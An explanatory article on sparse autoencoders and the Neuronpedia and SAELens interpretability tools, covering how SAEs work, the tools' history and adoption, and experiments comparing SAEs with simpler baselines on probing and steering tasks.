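# Neuronpedia, SAELens and the debate over sparse autoencoders in interpretability

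## Sparse autoencoders, Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website and public database for examining the internals of AI language models. SAELens is an open-source Python library for training and running sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break a model's internal numbers into parts a person may be able to interpret. Both belong to Decode Research, a small nonprofit, and are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

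Researchers doing this kind of work used to have to train an SAE, run a model over millions of words, store the results and build a viewer for them. With Neuronpedia and SAELens, they need only a browser or a few lines of code. Decode Research built both tools around SAEs in 2024, when hopes for the method were high, but later experiments have put its usefulness in dispute. The tools' value depends partly on how that dispute is resolved.

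### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a single list per token, called the residual stream. This list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use as a standard test case.

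Researchers often can't tell what a neuron, a single unit of the network, does just by collecting the texts that make it fire. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description covers all of these, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

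One suspected cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is a legal citation". A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features need directions that overlap and interfere with others. The interference does little harm if each feature is rare, because two overlapping features will seldom be present at once. If this is right, the natural unit is a direction in the activation space rather than a single neuron. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reasoned that one could then recover the features' directions by searching for a set of directions such that any activation can be rebuilt from just a few of them.

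### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it reads. Write x for the activation. The encoder turns x into a list f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. The entries of f are the latents, each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets (biases). Training adjusts the matrices and the biases over many activations to make this loss small:

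‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks.

For example, suppose an autoencoder has two input dimensions and three latents. Let the input be x = (2, 1), let the decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and set the biases to zero. An encoder with rows (0.95, 0), (0, 0.9) and (−1, 0) gives 1.9, 0.9 and −2. ReLU sets the last to 0, so the latents are (1.9, 0.9, 0). The decoder returns (1.9, 0.9), which is off by 0.1 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (1.9 + 0.9) = 0.028, and the loss is 0.02 + 0.028 = 0.048.

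Comparing different latent values shows what the penalty does. Latents of (2, 1, 0) reconstruct x exactly, with a loss of 0.03. Latents of (3, 1, 1) also reconstruct x exactly, because the third direction cancels part of the first, but their loss is 0.05. Without the penalty, both losses would be 0, and nothing would discourage latents that fire together and cancel out. The penalty also shrinks the latents. The loss is lowest at (1.995, 0.995, 0), a little below the true sizes, because reducing a latent slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. If λ rises to 2, the second latent drops to 0 and the SAE loses that part of x.

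Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. That sparse latents will also be readable ones is a bet, and Cunningham and colleagues tested it by scoring how well short written descriptions predicted when each latent fired. Their latents scored better on average than neurons or the directions from standard statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. (Their SAE was a simpler one: the decoder reuses the encoder's matrix, and there is no b_dec.)

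People in the field often call latents "features", and Neuronpedia's pages use the same term. A latent is a number in the SAE, while a feature is the property of the text that the number is supposed to track. Using one word for both is convenient, but it assumes that latents do track such properties.

### One SAE, from training run to web page

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), the researcher Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small. Each has 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Bloom followed *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's paper on SAEs, in keeping the encoder and decoder matrices separate and using the shared decoder bias from the equations above. Training on 300 million tokens of web text took about three hours.

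The layer-10 SAE is a typical example. On average, about 54 of its latents are active on a token, and its reconstructions account for 91% of the variance in the activations. When Bloom replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.52 (lower is better), so the SAE drops some information that the model uses. Bloom also acknowledged a harder problem. Without a good measure of interpretability, researchers can't easily tell whether tuning an SAE makes it more interpretable.

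SAELens handles this first stage. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, a researcher can use the library to train an SAE or load a trained one with `SAE.from_pretrained()`, which downloads the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The `encode()` function then converts activations into latents. The SAEs are ordinary modules in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, so they accept activations from any model whose dimensions match.

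A loaded SAE produces 24,576 unlabeled numbers per token, one for each latent. A dashboard for each latent helps people interpret them. Making the dashboards for the layer-10 SAE meant running GPT-2 Small on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each and recording where and how strongly every latent fired. Each dashboard shows the texts that activate the latent most strongly and the latent's density, which is the share of tokens on which it fires. It also lists the tokens that the latent promotes, calculated by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the final matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. This calculation skips any layers between the SAE and that matrix, so it only approximates the latent's real effect.

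Next, a language model receives the strongest examples and writes a short description of what they have in common, which serves as the latent's label. In an optional check, used by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model sees only the description and predicts the latent's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five latents in one of their SAEs, the scores ranged from 0.57 down to −0.11. The label with the negative score, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds reasonable but did not predict the latent's activations.

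Neuronpedia hosts a page for each latent at its own web address. The site's *SAE Features* guide explains the page's dashboard, labels, comment section, and a box where visitors can enter any text to see whether the latent fires. Visitors can search for latents by the wording of their labels, or run a passage through the model and rank the latents that respond. They can also steer the model, which means changing its output by adding to or altering its activations while it runs, for instance along one latent's direction. An API, which lets other programs request the same data and functions, has been open since March 2024.

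### Latent 16326 and its two labels

Latent 16326 of the layer-10 SAE has the address gpt2-small/10-res-jb/16326 on Neuronpedia. It fires on 0.170% of tokens and has two automatic labels: "names of locations like 'Peninsula' and 'Kiva'", from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "occurrences of specific terms related to configuration and political contexts", from GPT-4o mini. Nobody has scored either label.

The two descriptions have almost nothing in common, and neither fits the list of promoted tokens. Nine of the top ten tokens are "line" or "lines" in various spellings, and the tenth is "liner". Perhaps the latent fires on words that often come right before "line", such as "command" in computing, "party" in politics and "Peninsula" in the name of a railway. That would reconcile the descriptions with the token list, but it is no better tested than the other two hypotheses. A reader could test it by entering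 "party" in the test box, in sentences where "line" could follow and in sentences where it couldn't.

Both labels come from the same procedure, listed on Neuronpedia as *oai_token-act-pair*. Johnny Lin, the site's creator, adapted it from OpenAI's original. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that the procedure doesn't show the labelling model the promoted tokens and usually misses latents whose role is to predict the next token. Lin's new method shows the model both the promoted tokens and the tokens that come right after the strongest activations. For one latent, the old procedure had produced a mix of locations, political words and code, while the new one returned "cities".

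Promoted tokens aren't always reliable either. Another of Lin's examples had the old label "citation numbers". The token after each of its strongest activations was "8", but its promoted tokens were unrelated to 8.

Labels also change with choices unrelated to the latent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) list prompt wording and data selection among these choices, and call such settings "vibes-based". These problems matter more on a site with tens of millions of labels than in a single paper, because no one can check that many by hand. Someone who searches the labels for "line" will probably never find latent 16326, though they might find it by running a suitable sentence through the model. A label is a reasonable starting point, but researchers should test it on fresh text before building a result on it.

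### From a labelling game to shared infrastructure

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a game in which the public explained GPT-2 Small's neurons. Lin, a former Apple engineer, designed it as a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But Lin came to think that the game helped with only a small part of one research question.

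Austin Chen made the first grant through the funding site Manifund, giving $2,500 for the working demo, though he said he had little sense of whether it would help AI safety. By 9 February 2024, Lin had spent all the grants and was paying for the project himself while working more than 70 hours a week.

Neuronpedia changed course because of Bloom, who was then a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and had just released the GPT-2 SAEs. Lin wrote to tell Bloom that about the first 3,000 latents of each layer were already on Neuronpedia, adding, "I hope you don't mind". Neuronpedia soon had dashboards for all of the latents, about 295,000 in total. Under Bloom's direction, it shut down the game in early 2024 and began serving researchers who work with SAEs. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, solved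 its immediate funding problem.

SAELens seems to have grown out of the training code that Bloom published with the same SAEs, along with a warning that the codebase was "pretty crazy right now". Decode Research, which Bloom cofounded, became the home of both projects. An early grant application, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, lists a team of three: Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin. They sought funding for the computing power to produce 40 million dashboards, with labels, for Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind trained these SAEs on its Gemma 2 models and left their public display to the team.

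Decode Research can receive donations through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. The site also hosts Anthropic's research releases.

On 31 March 2025 Lin made Neuronpedia's code public, after the team had paused most new features for about two months to clean it up. The release included more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models, over 60 million latents and similar units, and over 50 million explanations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own models. Lin's main reason was that each collaboration with a research group had depended on Decode Research's own engineers, and with open code the researchers could write the parts they understood best. Lin said the main risk was that the code might be too poorly documented for outsiders to use.

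### Who maintains the tools now

Lin still runs Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the primary contributor, and in August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, software that runs the models behind the site's activations and steering. The Neuronpedia blog had a new post on 9 November 2026. Besides SAEs, the site now also covers attribution graphs and several other methods.

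Bloom wrote the original SAELens library but now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. David Chanin is the active developer, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026 Chanin added a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features, so that researchers can compare SAE designs on data where they already know the right answer. The library gained support for more SAEs on the Qwen and Olmo models in May. Each tool has other contributors, but one person seems to do most of its regular maintenance.

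## Evidence from use: papers, MATS projects and citations

Many researchers use SAELens and Neuronpedia, but it is harder to tell how much of their work would have happened without these tools. That depends on what was limiting them, and the likely obstacles are a shortage of computing power, the engineering work, a lack of trained SAEs, and the difficulty of comparing results across models.

### Which barriers the tools lower

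The tools help researchers most by giving them access to trained SAEs, although people outside Decode Research train most of these SAEs. In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 35 releases and credited seven to Bloom or Chanin. Most of the others came from companies and academic groups, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 alone has more than 64 million latents, according to Chanin and colleagues, which is about as many as the whole site had in March 2025.

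Both tools also save a lot of engineering if the SAE is already in the system. Adding a new one to Neuronpedia takes more work. The instructions for doing so were still marked "under construction" in an April 2026 copy held by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. The researcher uploads the SAE to Hugging Face, adds an entry to SAELens's list of known SAEs, and generates the dashboards, which takes 30 minutes to a few hours. The researcher then converts the files and has to email the Neuronpedia team to get them onto the public site.

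Whether computing power is a barrier depends on model size. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trained SAEs on models with 160 million and about 2 billion parameters, and each run took about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Larger models need more hardware even to run. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), a trial of a shared European computing cluster, needed five GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each for a 70-billion-parameter model.

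People who only want to inspect a large model can use Neuronpedia instead of finding their own hardware. In November 2025 Neuronpedia began running Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with an SAE from the company Goodfire. Each request could include up to four prompts of 256 tokens, or 1,024 tokens in all. Sending as much text as Bloom used to train the GPT-2 SAEs would take about 293,000 requests, so anyone who wants to train an SAE on a large model, including Decode Research, still has to find the hardware. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) list 14 new SAEs, each for a single layer of a different model, and thank the cloud company Modal for donating the computing power for two of them.

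Neither tool lets users inspect the activations of closed models. As Heithoff and colleagues point out, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside users access to activations through their APIs. Neuronpedia shows some diagrams that Anthropic made from its closed model Claude Haiku 3.5, but visitors can't run their own text through that model.

Comparability has improved least. The tools give SAEs a common file format and page layout, but that doesn't make their latents comparable. Brzozowski and Chung cite a result by Paulo and Belrose that two large SAEs trained on the same data may share as few as 30% of their latents. Labels have a similar problem. Neuronpedia's November 2025 update replaced many labels for Gemma 2 2B with ones from a newer method, but only at layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, so differences between the labels at layers 20 and 21 may come from the labelling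 method.

### What the usage figures count

Neuronpedia's best-known figures are its own counts, and the largest describe its contents, not how many people looked at them. Its March 2025 release included 60 million latents and covered 11 models. By October 2026, it had grown to 40 models and more than five terabytes of data.

The API figure is closer to a measure of use. In June 2025 Lin reported a recent record of 100,000 API calls in one day, but this is a count of calls, not people. Downloading one of the GPT-2 Small SAEs a latent at a time takes 24,576 calls, so four people doing this would almost reach the record. The 16 researchers in Heithoff and colleagues' trial made just over 700 requests on their busiest day, or about 44 each. At that rate, it would take nearly 2,300 people to match the record. Some Neuronpedia users probably do download latents one by one, since Lin and Chanin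 asked users in May 2026 not to.

SAELens had 2,577 downloads in a month around June 2024, shortly after the first release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page. Around April 2025 the figure was 16,800, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page. DepScope's *sae-lens* page listed 18,241 downloads a week on 1 May 2026, or about 78,000 a month. That is a thirtyfold rise in two years, although the two third-party services may count downloads differently.

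Download counts can also include automated installs. According to pepy.tech's page for *torchlens*, another interpretability library, the totals there include automated testing, in which a server may reinstall a package every time someone changes the code. Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, so some of SAELens's downloads are probably Neuronpedia's own.

Comparing downloads between libraries is even riskier. In April 2025 SAELens had about 87 times as many monthly downloads as dictionary_learning, a rival library that had 194. But dictionary_learning had been on the Python package index for only two months, and researchers had been able to copy its code from GitHub since 2024. The gap in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, is much smaller. In February 2026 Decode Research's SAELens repository had 1,220 stars, and SourcePulse's dictionary_learning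 page showed 322. Neuronpedia's repository had 794 in April 2026, but most visitors to the website have no reason to open its code.

The number of contributors is harder to inflate, and it shows that many people besides Chanin help fix or extend SAELens. Decode Research's GitHub page for the library listed 58 contributors in December 2025, and the project received 22 proposed code changes in one month early in 2026.

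Neither tool seems to have a reliable citation total, partly because the entries for SAELens vary. Decode Research now asks researchers to cite SAELens under the names Bloom, Tigges, Duong and Chanin. An older version of its notice, which survives in copies of the code, lists only Bloom and Chanin and gives a different web address. Brzozowski and Chung cite all four names with the old address. A citation index could treat these as three separate works. Neuronpedia has one entry, dated 2023, for everything the site has done since it was a game.

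Researchers also use software without citing it, sometimes without knowing they use it. Neuronpedia's server for labelling latents runs on delphi, a library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, but someone who reads a label on the site has little reason to cite delphi. A new tool can also be in use well before papers cite it. Chanin added the SynthSAEBench benchmark to SAELens in April 2026, and the MATS page for the benchmark's paper still showed zero citations in September.

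### What papers do with the tools

Four pieces of work from 2025 and 2026 show how much use can vary, but they are far too few to estimate how common each kind of use is.

The clearest example of training SAEs with SAELens comes from the library's own developer. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses SAELens's tools to generate artificial data and tests SAE designs on it.

Brzozowski and Chung, who work at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, used SAELens for only one part of their study, which examined how well the direction an SAE reads for each latent matches the direction it writes back. They used it to load existing SAEs for three models. In all three, the two directions matched well for many latents but hardly at all for a substantial share. They then used dictionary_learning to train their own SAEs to fix the problem.

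In one study, Giuseppe Birardi automated the grouping of latents in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the latents and tokens that contributed to an output. Birardi then checked the simplified graphs with Neuronpedia's scores. Neuronpedia featured the study in its newsletter, so it isn't a typical case.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) seems only to cite Neuronpedia, which its related work section mentions as a tool for inspecting latents. Its method works out a latent's role from the model's weights, without the example texts or automatic labels on Neuronpedia's pages. This paper and Birardi's would count the same in a citation total.

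Brzozowski and Chung's paper is probably the most informative of the four, because they had no part in building SAELens and chose it for one job and a rival for another. SAELens saved them from writing code to load SAEs from several sources, but they would probably have managed without it, since the weights were public and only one of their analyses relied on the loaded SAEs.

### MATS fellows as users and builders

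MATS projects are weaker evidence of adoption than they seem, because many of the fellows who used the tools had also built them or worked with people who had. The projects would otherwise be good evidence, since fellows are often new to the field and have limited time.

Chanin did much of the recent work on SAELens as a fellow in MATS 7.1, a later cohort than Bloom's. One project there was about JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires only above a learned threshold. Anthropic had described how it trained them but hadn't published sample code, and some researchers had given up on the design. Chanin added Anthropic's method to SAELens so that anyone could use it. The library helped here mainly by removing an engineering barrier.

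Chanin also added matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They can reconstruct activations very well. But nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers can't check whether better reconstruction means the SAE has learned the right ones.

SynthSAEBench makes that check possible. Some of its artificial features tend to occur together or are special cases of others, and they overlap as features in superposition would. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs, a design Chanin had added to SAELens, used the noise from this overlap to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. The benchmark also reproduced several problems that researchers had seen in SAEs trained on language models, including poor results when SAE latents serve as inputs to simple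 classifiers. Another of Chanin's MATS projects found that SAEs learn incorrect features when the researcher sets the wrong average number of active latents.

Two other fellows, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, worked on measuring SAE quality. With colleagues, they automated a test that removes misleading cues from a classifier by switching off latents unrelated to its task. A language model picks those latents instead of a human. In a larger project, they worked with Chanin, Lin, Tigges, Bloom and others to build SAEBench, which compares more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and has an interactive display on Neuronpedia. They found that better scores on the usual measures don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

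Clément Dumas, also affiliated with MATS, wrote nnterp, a library that helps researchers run the same experiment on different models. By January 2026, many of Neuronpedia's servers used nnterp.

The seven projects are the JumpReLU and matching-pursuit additions, the study of active latents, SynthSAEBench, Karvonen and Rager's test, SAEBench and nnterp. Three report faults in SAEs or in how researchers judge them, so using SAELens doesn't imply confidence in SAEs. Critics also need trained SAEs, and a library that supplies many designs in one format makes their work easier.

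Five of the seven have Bloom, Chanin, Lin or Tigges as an author. They show that MATS helped to produce the tools, but they are weak evidence of whether fellows with no connection to Decode Research chose to use them. A better test would be to check the code of every MATS interpretability project from a given year for SAELens or calls to Neuronpedia.

### Would the research have happened anyway?

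SAELens has direct substitutes, including dictionary_learning and EleutherAI's sparsify. In the copy at Ecosyste.ms, sparsify's developers describe it as a "lean, simple library with few configuration options", in contrast to libraries such as SAELens. Sparsify computes activations during training, so researchers don't need to store them. SourcePulse's *sparsify* page showed 695 stars in June 2026. Without SAELens, many of its users would probably have used one of these libraries instead, with some extra work and perhaps fewer ready-made SAEs.

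TransformerLens and NNsight let researchers read and change a model's activations, and SAELens works with either. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) explains the trade-off between them. TransformerLens requires someone to rewrite each type of model in a uniform format. The same experiment can then run on many models, but the rewritten version may behave slightly differently from the original. NNsight runs the original code, but the names of the parts differ from model to model, and changes to that code can disrupt experiments. One Hugging Face update changed the form in which Qwen and Llama layers return their activations, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message.

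nnterp adds uniform names and automatic checks on top of NNsight, for more than 50 model variants. These libraries probably deserve more credit than SAELens for making experiments comparable across models. In Heithoff and colleagues' trial, participants often preferred NNsight to TransformerLens, mainly because they could run it on remote hardware. But they had signed up for a service built on NNsight, so their preference is weak evidence about researchers in general.

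Neuronpedia is harder to replace, since none of these libraries offers a public collection of ready-made pages for tens of millions of latents. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope preceded it and supplied some of Lin's early data on neurons. Google DeepMind might also have built its own site for Gemma Scope if Decode Research hadn't offered. But several labs would then have had to build their own sites, and a researcher comparing their SAEs would have had to learn each one.

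The growth in use has other possible causes. SAEs were already attracting attention in 2023, before SAELens existed, and that interest would have increased downloads of any convenient library. Labs also released SAEs that few outsiders could have afforded to train. Google DeepMind's weights would have been useful without either tool, though less so to people who couldn't write their own viewer. The tools may also have made SAEs more popular, and we can't tell from download figures how much each contributed to the other.

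Coding agents are a more recent explanation. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool is now often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". This can't explain why people adopted SAELens in 2024, but it makes the library's code less valuable today, because an agent could write a basic SAE trainer from scratch.

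Agents also create new uses for the tools. In March 2025, Lin demonstrated that Claude Code could build a steering app from one prompt, and the app ran on Neuronpedia's components. Decode Research's library is also available as a skill for Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research. Chanin left Claude working overnight on SynthSAEBench, and by morning it had raised an SAE's F1 score, which combines how many true features the SAE finds with how often it is right, from 0.88 to 0.95. Claude could write the code, but it needed a benchmark with known answers to work against. Easier coding probably hurts SAELens more than Neuronpedia, because anyone who uses an agent to rebuild the website still has to pay to run the models and label the latents.

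On this evidence, the tools have saved many people time, but there is little to show that they caused research that wouldn't otherwise exist. Better evidence would need a comparison group. For example, if a lab has released SAEs for every layer of a model but Neuronpedia has pages for only a few, one could count how many later papers study each layer. If papers cluster on the layers with pages, and the lab hadn't already singled those layers out, the pages probably influenced what people studied, though not necessarily how much research they did.

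An experiment could test whether higher API limits lead to more research. Neuronpedia gives them free to researchers who ask by email. If it received more requests than it could meet, it could choose recipients by lottery and compare what the two groups had finished a year later. Heithoff and colleagues' trial came close to this, with 29 applicants for 16 places, but the organisers chose people partly for their expertise, so the accepted and rejected applicants would have differed anyway.

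## Controlled experiments on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders

We can't judge from the usage figures whether SAEs work, because researchers may adopt a method long before anyone tests it properly. No list of a real model's features exists to check latents against, so most of the experiments below test SAEs on a downstream task, which is one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability. They compare the SAE's results with those of a simpler method, called a baseline. SAEs have lost most of these comparisons, although some of the losses probably have more to do with the choice of task or latent than with SAEs themselves.

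### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported on a task where they had expected SAEs to have an advantage, which was detecting harmful requests even when a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safety training) disguises them. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled prompts. The SAE probes were similar classifiers that could use only one or a few latents.

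The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. It then tested them out of distribution, on data unlike the training data, using 3,850 prompts from other datasets and new jailbreaks. Some of these prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a nasty text in capitals. The team thought the SAE probes would do better on this test. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a few readable latents should capture only the concepts that matter.

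Instead, linear probes generalized better than probes on SAE latents. The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Linear probes scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse out of distribution. According to the report's summary, finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, but in the detailed results, probes on five or more latents came close to the linear probe, usually with a small gap remaining.

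The SAEs also discarded relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the best latents for telling the two classes apart seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. It removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. This probably also helped the linear probes, the baseline that outperformed the SAEs, because they might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

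The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several and still saw value in work on their known faults. But it no longer expected SAEs, or relatives such as transcoders, to transform interpretability soon, and it suspected that the field had over-invested in them. The harmful-intent result alone would not have led to this decision. The team also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

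Smith and colleagues doubted that even a perfect SAE should be expected to win their test. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, and an SAE may have latents for accidental patterns that are as clean as its latents for relevant ones. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the comments that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person who understands the latents choose which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people do want to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do this and SAEs can't.

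The result seems to provide little evidence about whether latents match the model's own concepts, but good evidence against using a sparse SAE probe as a detector when labelled examples are available.

### Probing under four difficult conditions

A single task could have been one that SAEs happen to be bad at. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a MATS project, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting ungrammatical sentences to recognising front-page headlines. They ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

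For each dataset, the researchers chose the probing method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and again with SAE probes added. If SAEs offer something extra, adding the probes should raise the average test score. Under normal conditions, SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

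Kantamneni and colleagues then tested four harder conditions in which they thought SAEs might help. In the first three, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these. In the fourth, they changed the test data in eight datasets, for example by translating it, and ordinary linear probes did better overall than SAE probes.

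In one of these failures, a latent that detects the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it fired on the English words and not at all on the French ones. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't specify a language.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look more useful than they are. SAE probes that used latents from only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

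They also ran a test close to the one Marks proposed, but with a language model in place of the person. For three of the out-of-distribution tasks, OpenAI's o1 ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top latent raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, which was small compared with the drop caused by the change of data. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, and people who examined the latents closely might choose better than a model reading labels.

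Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAE for their out-of-distribution tests because Neuronpedia already had labels for that SAE's latents. This is a small piece of direct evidence that the site affects which SAEs people study.

### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The study also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

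| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
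| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks. At steering, SAEs did better than linear probes but much worse than asking the model to include the concept.

The two SAE rows suggest that poor labels caused much of the SAEs' weakness in detection. Choosing a latent using labelled examples instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor SAE results on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which they say tend to describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. However, choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering.

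Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly influence the next words, and few do both. When they strongly amplified a latent that detects "primary", the model repeated the word "school". Amplifying a latent that promotes "hair" led it to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. To find latents of the second kind, they amplify each one on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the tokens it should promote become likely. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

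With the filter, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. These scores are close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580. However, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the AxBench experiment without the filter, so the filter itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all concepts.

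In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that fire on Stack Exchange posts with a given user-chosen tag, such as "baseball", and steered with the best matches. On several of the 11 forums, SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. SAEs still scored below prompting, which did better on these tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the tags were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

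These replies show that the original AxBench scores understate what a well-chosen latent can do, but prompting is still the practical way to get a model to talk about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where it can be used to check whether a label describes a latent's effect.

Later work has continued to focus on how to select latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity best matches a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering towards it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that a latent's similarity to its neighbours in the decoder partly predicts how much steering it needs. On Qwen3-8B, this similarity predicted whether a latent would respond to steering, but not how strongly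 to steer the ones that did.

### Which SAEs are better?

Researchers have usually judged whether new SAE designs are improvements by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is an unreliable guide. It used eight measures to compare seven designs, trained in several sizes on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

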